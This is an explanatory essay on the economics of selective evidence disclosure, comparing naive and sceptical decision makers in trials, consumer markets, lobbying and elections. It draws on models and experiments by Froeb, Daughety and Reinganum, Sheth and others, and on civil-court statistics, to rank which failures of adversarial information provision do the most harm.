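A sceptical jury that knew the plaintiff was paying three times as much per expert could correct for it by counting each of his reports three times. The calculation would still hold, because the ratio of H to T stays the same. Each litigant would present three reports, and the jury would treat them as nine against three. A naive jury could follow the same rule if someone who knew both sides' costs set the rule for it.

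Froeb and Kobayashi's jury is also biased, because it starts with beliefs about who is liable. In the $64,000 case, suppose the jurors favour the plaintiff as strongly as if they had seen six reports on his side. He then needs to present only three, while the defendant still presents three. The jury ends up where nine reports against three would have put it, so the bias only saves the plaintiff money.

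This works only when both litigants choose to produce evidence, as Froeb and Kobayashi state. If the jurors' bias were worth twelve reports, the plaintiff would present nothing and the defendant would stop at two. The award would be 12 ÷ 14, or about 86 percent.

### Objections to the naive jury result

Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, find that competition does not remove every kind of bias. Froeb and Kobayashi's bias adds a fixed amount of imaginary evidence, which a litigant can offset with real evidence. But some jurors may give more weight to everything one side presents. If experts cost both sides the same and a jury counted each of the plaintiff's reports three times, the award in the earlier case would rise from 75 to 90 percent. They also find that strong prior beliefs lower the quality of the cases that plaintiffs bring and defendants contest, and that making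 the loser pay the winner's legal costs may worsen the effects of a strong bias.

Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, object that the result depends on the litigants being in symmetrical positions and on the way in which the model generates evidence. In their own model, each side consults experts one at a time and presents only the most favourable estimate. The court then takes the average of the two. If one expert's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w centred on the true harm d, the average award is

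d + ½ × [√(w × c₂) − √(w × c₁)],

where c₁ is the plaintiff's cost per expert and c₂ the defendant's.

Suppose the true harm is $100,000 and experts' estimates range from $50,000 to $150,000. If an expert costs each side $1,000, the plaintiff presents an estimate of $140,000 on average and the defendant one of $60,000, so the average award is correct. If an expert instead costs the plaintiff $9,000 and the defendant still $1,000, the plaintiff accepts the first estimate above $90,000. The estimate he presents then averages $120,000, and the award averages $90,000.

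In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the outcome can be biased even when both sides face equal costs. If very high estimates are rare but possible, a high cost of hiring experts favours the defendant, because the plaintiff gives up before he finds such an estimate, while a low cost favours the plaintiff. A trial that settles liability before damages adds another bias. If he is found liable, the defendant loses the award plus the cost of contesting its size, while the plaintiff gains the award minus his own cost. The defendant therefore has more at stake at the liability stage and searches harder for evidence.

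Daughety and Reinganum's court does not try to work out what the litigants have left out, partly because it cannot observe how many experts they consulted or what each one cost. The law also restricts what courts may infer, so a court may behave naively even when its judges are not naive. For example, some courts must not draw any conclusion from missing evidence when a party relies on the privilege against self-incrimination.

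The bias is also hard to correct because the court lacks information. It could tax the side that finds evidence more cheaply, but it would have to know how many experts that side had consulted, and that side could understate the number. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that courts might obtain some evidence independently, as they often do in child custody disputes.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with one that averages a neutral sample. The litigants know more than a neutral investigator but select what they show, and neither arrangement is always better.

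Botelho challenges the assumptions that litigants report only favourable evidence and that the court follows a rule they know in advance. A court that expects exaggeration might compensate for it, so a litigant might gain by admitting something unfavourable. When Botelho lets the court choose whom to rely on, its prior beliefs do affect the outcome.

Litigants can also select an interpretation of evidence that everyone has seen. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) analyse a court that chooses between two interpretations but cannot be sure which is more likely to be right. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger payoff if it does. They find that the court's decisions are biased towards the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This result is less favourable to adversarial trials than Froeb's earlier paper on naive juries.

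### One advocate with many items

Selection can mislead people even when an advocate shows everything he is allowed to show. Suppose a good product pleases two thirds of its customers, a bad one pleases one third, and the two kinds are equally likely. A seller may quote one customer. If he has had only one customer, and she was pleased, a buyer should put the chance that the product is good at two thirds. If he has had ten, he can almost always find a pleased one even when the product is bad, so the quotation is very weak evidence. A sceptic would put the chance at 50.4 percent, while a naive buyer would still put it at two thirds.

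A critic who quotes one displeased customer brings the naive buyer's belief back to one half, about what a sceptic would believe. This corrects her optimism but does not tell her whether the product is good. When each side can choose from many items and show only one, the naive buyer and the sceptic end up almost equally ignorant.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested selective disclosure in a laboratory. A sender knew the true state and saw several imperfect signals of it. He could show a receiver some of the signals but could not alter them. The receiver then guessed the state and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender wanted her guess to be high. Senders could show either one signal or three, and they had exactly that many to choose from, or ten, or fifty.

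As in earlier experiments, senders often concealed bad signals when they could show every signal they had. When they had more signals than they could show, concealment became rare, and most filled the available space with their best signals. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of available signals rose, but their guesses were still too high in every version. Their mistakes about concealed and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection did more harm overall because it was much more common.

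Some senders were more honest than the theory predicts. Most came close to showing their best signals, but a minority, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", did so only when the state was high. When it was low, they held back signals that would have misled the receiver. This made the evidence more informative than predicted, especially when senders had many signals to choose from.

These results raise doubts about laws that require a fixed amount of disclosure. If a seller with fifty test results must publish three, he can choose the best three. Farina and colleagues find that such a rule has little effect when senders have many more signals than they can show, because they already show as many as they can. A ban on selection would be hard to enforce because selection is hard to detect.

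The experiment had only one sender, so it does not show how well a rival would correct the receivers' mistakes. The experimenters also told receivers how many signals the sender had, which real buyers and jurors often do not know.

That knowledge can matter a lot to a sceptic. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most three more, he can publish three extra results to prove that he has hidden nothing. If she doesn't know the maximum, he may be unable to prove this, and her suspicion can hurt him. A naive receiver assumes that she has seen every result, so she never becomes suspicious. Dai and colleagues had drug companies in mind, and they cite a finding that only 41 percent of 4,209 clinical trials due to report results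 in the United States in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

### Rivals who tailor their messages

An advocate who knows his audience can show each person a different item. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, give the example of ski resorts that use Facebook to advertise family activities to married users with children, and snowboarding and parties to younger users. In their model, a product has two attributes and an advertisement has room for only one. A seller who knows a customer's tastes picks the attribute she will like more, while a seller who knows nothing about her picks at random. Hoffmann and colleagues call sceptical customers wary and naive ones unwary.

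Suppose a resort has two attributes, each worth between 0 and 1 to a customer, with every value equally likely, and she values the resort at their sum. If the resort shows her a randomly chosen attribute that she values at 0.6, she should expect 0.5 from the other, or 1.1 in total. If the resort has instead picked the attribute she likes more, the other must be worth less than 0.6, or 0.3 on average. A wary customer therefore values the resort at 0.9, while an unwary one still values it at 1.1.

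When two resorts both tailor their advertisements and charge the same price, the unwary customer loses nothing. She overestimates both resorts but still chooses the one whose advertised attribute she likes more, as a wary customer would. Hoffmann and colleagues find more generally that selection does not affect an unwary customer's choice when the competing sellers are in the same position.

Tailoring can even help her. In this example, the resort she chooses is worth 1.17 on average, before subtracting the price, if each resort advertises an attribute at random. That rises to 1.20 if each advertises the attribute she likes better, and would rise to 1.23 if she could see all four. When she sees the better attribute, she also learns something about the other, because if the better one is poor, both must be. The customer quotations were less useful because each showed only that one customer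 was pleased, and a seller with ten customers could nearly always find one who was.

Unwary customers do worse when only one resort tailors its advertisements. That resort attracts two thirds of them but only 52 percent of wary customers. The unwary customers' choices are then worth 1.17 on average, compared with about 1.19 for wary customers.

The larger danger comes from personalized prices. Suppose there is only one resort, it costs nothing to run, and each customer has an alternative worth 1. The resort charges each customer the most she will pay, so a wary customer ends up as well off as with the alternative. An unwary customer ends up 0.08 worse off on average, because she pays for an attribute that turns out to be worth less than she thought.

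With two such resorts, the one she prefers can charge her only the difference between what the two are worth to her. The next table shows her average gain after paying.

| What both resorts advertise | Wary customer | Unwary customer |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The attribute she likes more | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The unwary customer now does better than the wary one. She adds the same 0.5 to both resorts for the attributes she has not seen, while the wary customer adds less to the resort with the worse advertisement. The resorts therefore look more alike to the unwary customer, so the one she chooses cannot charge her as much.

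Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that privacy laws requiring consent before a firm collects personal data help only unwary customers, and only when firms can set individual prices and competition is weak or one-sided. In other cases, such laws can hurt customers. Firms may be better off if none of them tailors its advertisements, but each is tempted to tailor its own secretly. A consent requirement can help them resist that temptation, which hurts customers who would have learned more from tailored advertisements.

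## Which failures are most likely in practice

Competing advocates can fail to inform a naive decision maker for several reasons. They may all want a fact hidden, or the advocate who would reveal it may be absent or unaware of it. Their claims may be impossible to check, each advocate may be able to prove facts only about his own side, or the decision maker may see only a selected part of the evidence. Which of these failures matters most depends on how often the conditions for it arise, how much the decision maker then loses, and whether anyone has both the motive and the means to correct her.

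A rare failure can do more harm than a common one. Suppose one failure occurs in 40 of every 100 disputes and costs $100 each time it goes uncorrected. If half of these mistakes are corrected, the total loss is $2,000. Another failure occurs in only 5 of every 100 disputes, but it costs $1,000 each time and is never corrected, so the total loss is $5,000.

People with a reason to reveal information often don't have the evidence themselves. The patient suing his hospital was in this position. The two sellers whose products shared an ingredient had the evidence, but neither had a reason to reveal it.

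### How much a rival adds in the laboratory

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested whether a rival makes up for a decision maker's naivety. The 173 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, played 30 rounds without learning the results. Each advocate saw a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and could show it or leave a blank, but could not lie. The decision maker then guessed the number. She earned more the closer her guess was to the truth, and the advocate earned more the higher she guessed.

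In one version, the decision maker faced a single advocate. In the other, she faced two, each with his own number, and also said which one she preferred. The computer then picked her favourite with 75 percent probability, and only the advocate it picked earned anything. The table shows how often advocates disclosed each number.

| Number | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
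| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition mainly led advocates to disclose more middling numbers. It did not make decision makers more suspicious of a blank. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.29 with one advocate and 2.23 with two, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hidden numbers actually averaged 1.85 and 1.62, so decision makers were too optimistic by 0.44 and 0.62. By Eyster and Rabin's formula, their χ was roughly 0.4 in both versions, a little closer to full rationality than to complete naivety. Seeing one advocate's number next to the other's blank did not help them either. They underestimated how often advocates with good numbers disclosed them, so they thought a blank could easily hide a good number.

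Decision makers still earned significantly more with two advocates, because they had to guess less often. This supports the view that a rival can protect people who do not learn to interpret silence. But the experiment paid decision makers for accuracy, which gave them an unusual reason to prefer an advocate who disclosed, since a disclosed number is easy to report accurately. When one advocate showed a 2 and the other showed nothing, they preferred the first in 74 of 78 cases, although they guessed that an undisclosed number was slightly higher than 2. A naive shopper who made the same guess and wanted the better product would tend to choose the seller who showed nothing, so a seller with a 2 would have less reason to disclose.

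The benefit also looks smaller when measured by how much decision makers would overpay. If each had bought every product at the value she reported, the published averages imply that she would have overpaid by about 0.2 per product in both versions. Advocates were silent less often when they competed, but she misjudged each silence by more. Sheth contrasts her results with an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang, in which competition also increased disclosure, but buyers did not account for how sellers selected evidence and were no better off.

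Each advocate in Nottingham could disclose only his own number, so the experiment did not test what happens when an advocate can expose a rival. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) came closer to testing this. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and a decision maker had to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. An advocate who wanted the guess to be red could choose a perfect test, no test or a biased test. The biased test gave a red result for every red ball and for one in five blue balls. Its result was therefore red 44 percent of the time, and 68 percent of those red results were right, so the decision maker did best to believe them. In a second version, an opponent who wanted the guess to be blue saw the first test and its result, then chose a test of his own.

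In theory, the threat of an opponent should make the first advocate choose the perfect test, but in practice the biased test remained his most common choice. He earned about as much from it as from the perfect test, because opponents did not always choose the best reply and decision makers did not always follow that reply when opponents chose it. Decision makers still received more information and earned more, and most of the additional information came from the opponent's own tests. An opponent may therefore help more by providing information than by making the first advocate honest, so a potential opponent who seldom speaks may help less.

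### What competing firms have disclosed

Field studies are harder to interpret because researchers rarely know what firms have hidden. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, avoided this problem by comparing salad dressings before and after an American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and sales of the fattiest fell significantly once shoppers could see how much fat they contained.

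If shoppers had been fully sceptical, moderately fatty dressings would have been labelled voluntarily too, and the fattiest would have lost few further sales when the law took effect. The fattiest dressings had apparently kept some customers because they had no labels, and competition from low-fat brands had not fully corrected this. Naivety may not be the only cause, though, because some shoppers may not have thought about fat until a label drew their attention to it.

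Competition seems to have had mixed effects on American health maintenance organizations (HMOs), health plans that usually cover only care from participating doctors and hospitals. Since 1991, HMOs have been able to ask a non-profit body to inspect and accredit them. Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives* studied their decisions up to 1998. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 for preparation, and the public could find out the result even if the inspectors refused accreditation. By the end of 1998, 36 percent of HMOs had applied. These were mostly large HMOs, and together they covered 69 percent of all HMO patients.

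Jin compared some 3,000 counties over eight years. Counties with more competing HMOs were more likely to have at least one apply for accreditation but less likely to have every HMO apply, and the average share of applicants was lower. The earliest applications came from the most competitive counties. Jin attributes this pattern to HMOs using disclosure to stand out from one another. An HMO whose competitors have all disclosed may do better by serving customers who care less about quality. Competition therefore helped patients who only wanted to find one accredited plan, but it left more of the alternatives unexamined.

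Jin warns that these are correlations. HMOs may enter counties where customers' tastes vary more, and those tastes may also affect disclosure. The expense of accreditation could also explain why some plans don't disclose, even if patients are fully sceptical. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, also suggests that even a good plan may prefer not to advertise its quality, because a reputation for good care may attract people who need a lot of it.

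Sheth suggests that her results differ from Jin's because HMOs can build local reputations and compete on price, while her advocates could compete only through disclosure. Real firms are usually more like the HMOs, so the Nottingham results look optimistic as a guide to markets. However, Mathios and Jin both studied markets from before shoppers could look up products on their phones. Online reviews may since have revealed many hidden faults, although Ispano and Schwardmann point out that reviews could also leave people who do not use them more vulnerable to exploitation.

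### Civil cases with one side missing

In courts, we can at least count how often an advocate is missing. In 2015, the National Center for State Courts published a study of more than 900,000 American civil cases from 2012 and 2013, drawn from 152 courts in ten counties. NCCRC's *3/4 of civil cases have one unrepresented party* (2015) quotes its finding that at least one party, usually the defendant, had no lawyer in more than three quarters of the cases. (NCCRC is the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, an American group that campaigns for lawyers for people who cannot afford them.)

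In debt collection cases, lawyers represented 98 percent of the plaintiffs but only 16 percent of the defendants, according to a profile in *Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*. The State Justice Institute's *New report on the landscape of civil litigation in state courts* reports that more than half of all the civil cases concerned low-value debts, small claims, or disputes between landlords and tenants, and that three quarters of the judgments were for $5,200 or less. Most cases ended through an administrative process, without a contest between the two sides.

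A slide presentation of *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* compares the study's results with a 1992 survey. The share of defendants with a lawyer fell from 97 to 46 percent, while the share of plaintiffs with one hardly changed. The 46 percent probably refers only to the higher trial courts, since fewer than a quarter of cases across the whole study had lawyers on both sides. The slides also show that only about 4 percent of all cases ended in a trial or another ruling on the merits.

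Recent figures from England and Wales show a similar lack of opposition. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims from April to June 2026. Over the same months, according to the Law Gazette (2026), defendants contested 82,000 claims and 12,000 went to trial. The courts issued 368,000 judgments, 94 percent of them by default, which usually means that the defendant did not respond. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 454,000 new claims, 65,000 defended claims and 13,000 trials for the last three months of 2025. Both periods had about one defended claim for every seven new ones.

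Family courts have a different problem, because often neither side has a lawyer. Today's Family Lawyer reports that this was true of nearly half of the private family cases, mostly disputes between separated parents, that ended between January and March 2026. Both sides had a lawyer in only 13 percent. Two parents without lawyers may be evenly matched, but both may fail to bring out facts a lawyer would have known to prove.

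These figures don't measure how many decisions were wrong. Many people who ignore a claim for an unpaid debt do owe the money, and some defendants without a lawyer present their case well. But there are so many undefended claims that even a low error rate would matter. If 1% of default judgments in England and Wales were unjustified, that would be about 3,500 in three months.

These defaults also show how scepticism about silence can go wrong. A defendant may be silent because the papers went to an old address or because he did not understand them. A court that treated his silence like a seller's would conclude that he had no good defence, even if he had one. The court should therefore draw a weaker conclusion from a tenant's silence than from a bank's.

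### Trials, markets, lobbying and elections

A civil trial with competent lawyers on both sides comes fairly close to meeting Milgrom and Roberts's assumptions. The two sides' payoffs are roughly constant-sum, discovery gives each side access to the other's documents, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution. The main danger is that one side can afford to search harder for evidence. This misleads even a naive jury that would reach the right answer if evidence cost both sides the same. Few disputes reach a trial like this, however. In an undefended case, the defendant has the strongest motive to correct a mistake but may not have the means. The judge could ask for the evidence herself, but she has little time for a claim worth $2,000. In settlements and plea bargains, both sides may want the judge to hear the same edited account.

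In a consumer market, a buyer usually loses little from each mistake, but there are many buyers. If ten million shoppers each overpay by $2 for a bottle of salad dressing, they lose $20 million in total. Yet none of them would pay for a laboratory test, and even the seller of a low-fat rival has little reason to. Buyers can learn from experience whether they like the taste, but not whether the dressing raises their risk of heart disease. Sellers' products may also share a fault, or sellers may agree not to advertise a virtue, as in the carmakers' cartel. Consumer magazines and regulators can correct some of these mistakes, but they cannot test everything.

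Lobbying often leaves one side unrepresented, as in the town council's decision about a bypass, where nobody spoke for the taxpayers. Suppose a proposed rule would earn each of five companies $4 million and cost each of ten million households $3, doing $10 million more harm than good. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but no household will spend a day writing to an agency to save $3. The companies do not need to hide anything from each other, and may even disagree publicly about the details. A naive official who hears from all five still learns nothing about the households, despite learning a lot about the industry.

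Officials have some protection. A lobbyist who needs to come back next year risks losing access if someone catches him lying, and many legislatures employ researchers whose pay does not depend on the outcome of a vote. Some bills also set one wealthy industry against another, which gives each side the motive and the means to expose the other's false claims. But hearing from more people may not be enough. Wu and Ye describe an experiment by Battaglini and colleagues, who found that several committees with different preferences did not give a legislature significantly more information than one committee did. They thought the additional information tended to confuse the legislature.

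In a two-candidate election, any fact that would change the result helps one of the candidates. Each has a strong motive to expose the other, and much of the evidence, such as past votes and court records, is public. But suppose both candidates know that taxes will have to rise whoever wins, and both say they won't. If the truth would hurt them equally, hiding it doesn't change who wins. It still harms voters, because they never get to choose between honest plans for raising the money.

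Claims about the future are a bigger problem in campaigns. Nobody can prove before an election that a candidate will keep a promise or that his policy will create jobs. Voters also have little reason to check the claims they could check, because a single vote almost never decides the result. American law punishes false advertising for products much more readily than false claims by candidates, so candidates risk less by lying than advertisers do. Voters who hear mainly from one side may not hear the opponent's reply. In many American state legislative elections, only one of the two main parties runs a candidate.

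The next table compares the five failures in these settings. An entry is marked "strong" if counts or field data from the setting itself support it, "moderate" if documented cases or relevant experiments support it, and "weak" if it rests mainly on reasoning about how the setting works.

| Failure | Two-party trial | Consumer market | Lobbying | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every advocate wants the fact hidden | Unlikely at trial, because mistakes help one side and hurt the other; likelier in settlements and pleas (moderate) | Likely where sellers share a fault or fear the same regulation (moderate) | Likely when industries agree and others would pay (weak) | Unlikely to change which of two candidates wins; may keep an issue out of the campaign (weak) |
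| One side is absent, uninformed or poorer | Very common in civil courts (strong on missing lawyers, weak on wrong decisions) | Common, because few buyers or small rivals can investigate (weak) | Very common when costs are spread thinly (weak) | Common in one-sided districts, less so in close races (weak) |
| Nobody can check the claims | Less common, because witnesses face questions and penalties (weak) | Common for quality that buyers cannot observe (moderate) | Common for forecasts of a law's effects (weak) | Very common, because promises concern the future (weak) |
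| Each side can prove only its own facts | Limited by discovery when both sides can afford it (weak) | Common where records are private, as with health plans (moderate) | Common, because firms hold their own cost data (weak) | Limited, because opponents can search public records (weak) |
| The decision maker sees only a selection | Common, but the two selections may offset each other (moderate) | Common, because advertisements and labels are short (moderate) | Very common, though staff can help (moderate) | Very common, because most voters see only fragments (weak) |

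### Which failure does the most harm

An absent or weaker opponent probably does the most harm. This problem is common in civil courts, and the same reasoning suggests that it is common in lobbying. In the example of the hospital and the patient, the patient's ignorance raised the naive decision maker's error rate from 5 percent to 35 percent. The problem is also hard to correct, because the person with the best reason to speak is unable to.

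Claims that nobody can check are the second most likely cause of failure. They are very common in campaigns and common in markets, and a rival who knows they are false may have no way to prove it. A naive decision maker ignores them, but then has to decide without the facts. These claims may well be the most likely cause in election campaigns, where voters must judge promises and close races usually have two active opponents.

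Facts that every advocate wants hidden are the third most likely cause of failure, though this ranking is the least certain. Hiding them can do great harm, and by definition no advocate will correct the mistake. But this failure has stricter conditions than a missing opponent does. The advocates must all gain from the same mistake or compensate each other for it, and no advocate or outsider can reveal the fact.

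Selected evidence is probably more common than missing opponents, but much of it does limited harm when two sides select in opposite directions. Unless there is a strict limit on what each side may show, it is most dangerous when unequal resources let one side search longer or reach a larger audience. Evidence that each side can give only about itself ranks last, because rivals can often test each other's products or demand each other's records, and when they can't, a naive buyer's mistakes may be modest. In the example with two sellers, the buyer chose the worse product in 12 percent of cases.

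Known cases are a biased sample of the failures, so this ranking may reflect what is easy to count. Court clerks record when a defendant had no lawyer, but not when both sides agreed to leave out a fact. The carmakers' agreement became known because one of them confessed, and cases in which nobody confesses are missing from the evidence.

Even rare hidden agreement between the two sides could overturn the ranking. Suppose 60 of every 100 disputes have an absent or weaker side, a tenth of those end in a wrong decision because of it, and each wrong decision does 1 unit of harm. The total is 6 units per 100 disputes. Facts that both sides hide, if each did 6 units of harm, would match that total by arising in just one dispute in a hundred. If outsiders discover only one in twenty of these facts, they will find one in every 2,000 disputes, so finding few cases would not show that the problem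 is minor.

The absence of a lawyer shows that one side lacked help, but the court may still have decided correctly, and the sums in most of these cases are small. A single concealed fact about a widely used drug could do more harm than thousands of wrong judgments about debts. Someone who cares most about rare disasters therefore has good reason to rank shared concealment first. The case for ranking the missing opponent first is strongest in civil courts and weaker in markets and lobbying.

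Better evidence would have to come from sources that do not depend on an advocate confessing. Mathios could see what the makers of salad dressings had hidden because a law later forced all of them to disclose it. Researchers could look for similar laws in other markets and check whether buyers or officials then changed their decisions. They could also investigate a random sample of settlements, plea bargains and undefended claims and compare the facts with what the judge heard. This would be expensive, and the parties might resist it, but even a small random sample would give a better estimate of how often advocates conceal information than a long list of scandals would.

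### Matching the remedy to the failure

Scepticism helps when silence contains information that a naive decision maker misses. It would help a buyer whose sellers can prove only their own quality, and a court that hears a well-informed hospital and a poorly informed patient. It would also help buyers of products with a shared ingredient, if sellers could prove safety and had a reason to do so.

People can learn some of this, but general distrust may not be enough. In the Nottingham experiment, guesses about hidden numbers fell by about 0.017 per round, or half a point over the whole experiment, even though nobody told the decision makers whether they had been right. Those who solved at least one of three reasoning puzzles had more accurate beliefs about what a blank meant, but higher scores on a scepticism questionnaire did not significantly predict better beliefs. Teaching people to ask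 "Who would have told me if this were good?" may therefore work better than telling them to trust nobody.

Who takes the course also matters, since educating only some buyers in a competitive market can backfire. Ispano and Schwardmann recommend that regulators first look for evidence that buyers are paying more than products are worth, and that they collect data on customer satisfaction.

Scepticism does not help much when innocent advocates cannot prove their innocence. If sellers can prove that a product is harmful but not that it is safe, buyers need another advocate who gains from exposing the harm. Officials also need another advocate when the ones they hear from do not know or care about the people who will pay. A consumer group or a taxpayers' representative could speak for those people, but needs secure funding and must be hard to buy off. Wu and Ye's results suggest that this advocate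 should investigate and speak in ordinary cases, since the threat of a reply did not reliably make the other side honest.

When nobody can check a claim, adding a second advocate who claims the opposite achieves little. The decision maker needs verification, such as an audit, a laboratory test or a warranty that a dishonest seller could not afford. Penalties for lying can also help, but only if she starts giving unproven claims some weight. Promises are harder to verify, but a voter can check whether a candidate kept his previous ones, which at least gives the candidate more reason to keep the next one.

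Equalizing resources is the more direct remedy when an opponent exists but cannot find or present the facts. Free legal help for a tenant, or an order that a hospital hand over its records, helps the person who has a motive to reveal the evidence do so. When a lawyer would cost more than the dispute is worth, a rule about proof may partly substitute for one. For example, a court could refuse to enter a default judgment for a debt until the creditor files the contract and a record of payments. A naive clerk can check whether those papers are in the file without guessing why the defendant said nothing. But if the creditor's records are wrong, the clerk will not learn from them that the defendant has already paid.

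An independent investigator is most useful when both sides want to hide the same fact, or when neither has a reason to look for it. He must be able to get evidence without relying on either side, which a probation officer often can't do. An official who studies a proposed rule using the industry's figures may miss the costs the industry left out. An investigator who can examine only a few cases should choose some of them at random, because the advocates won't point him to the ones they want to hide.
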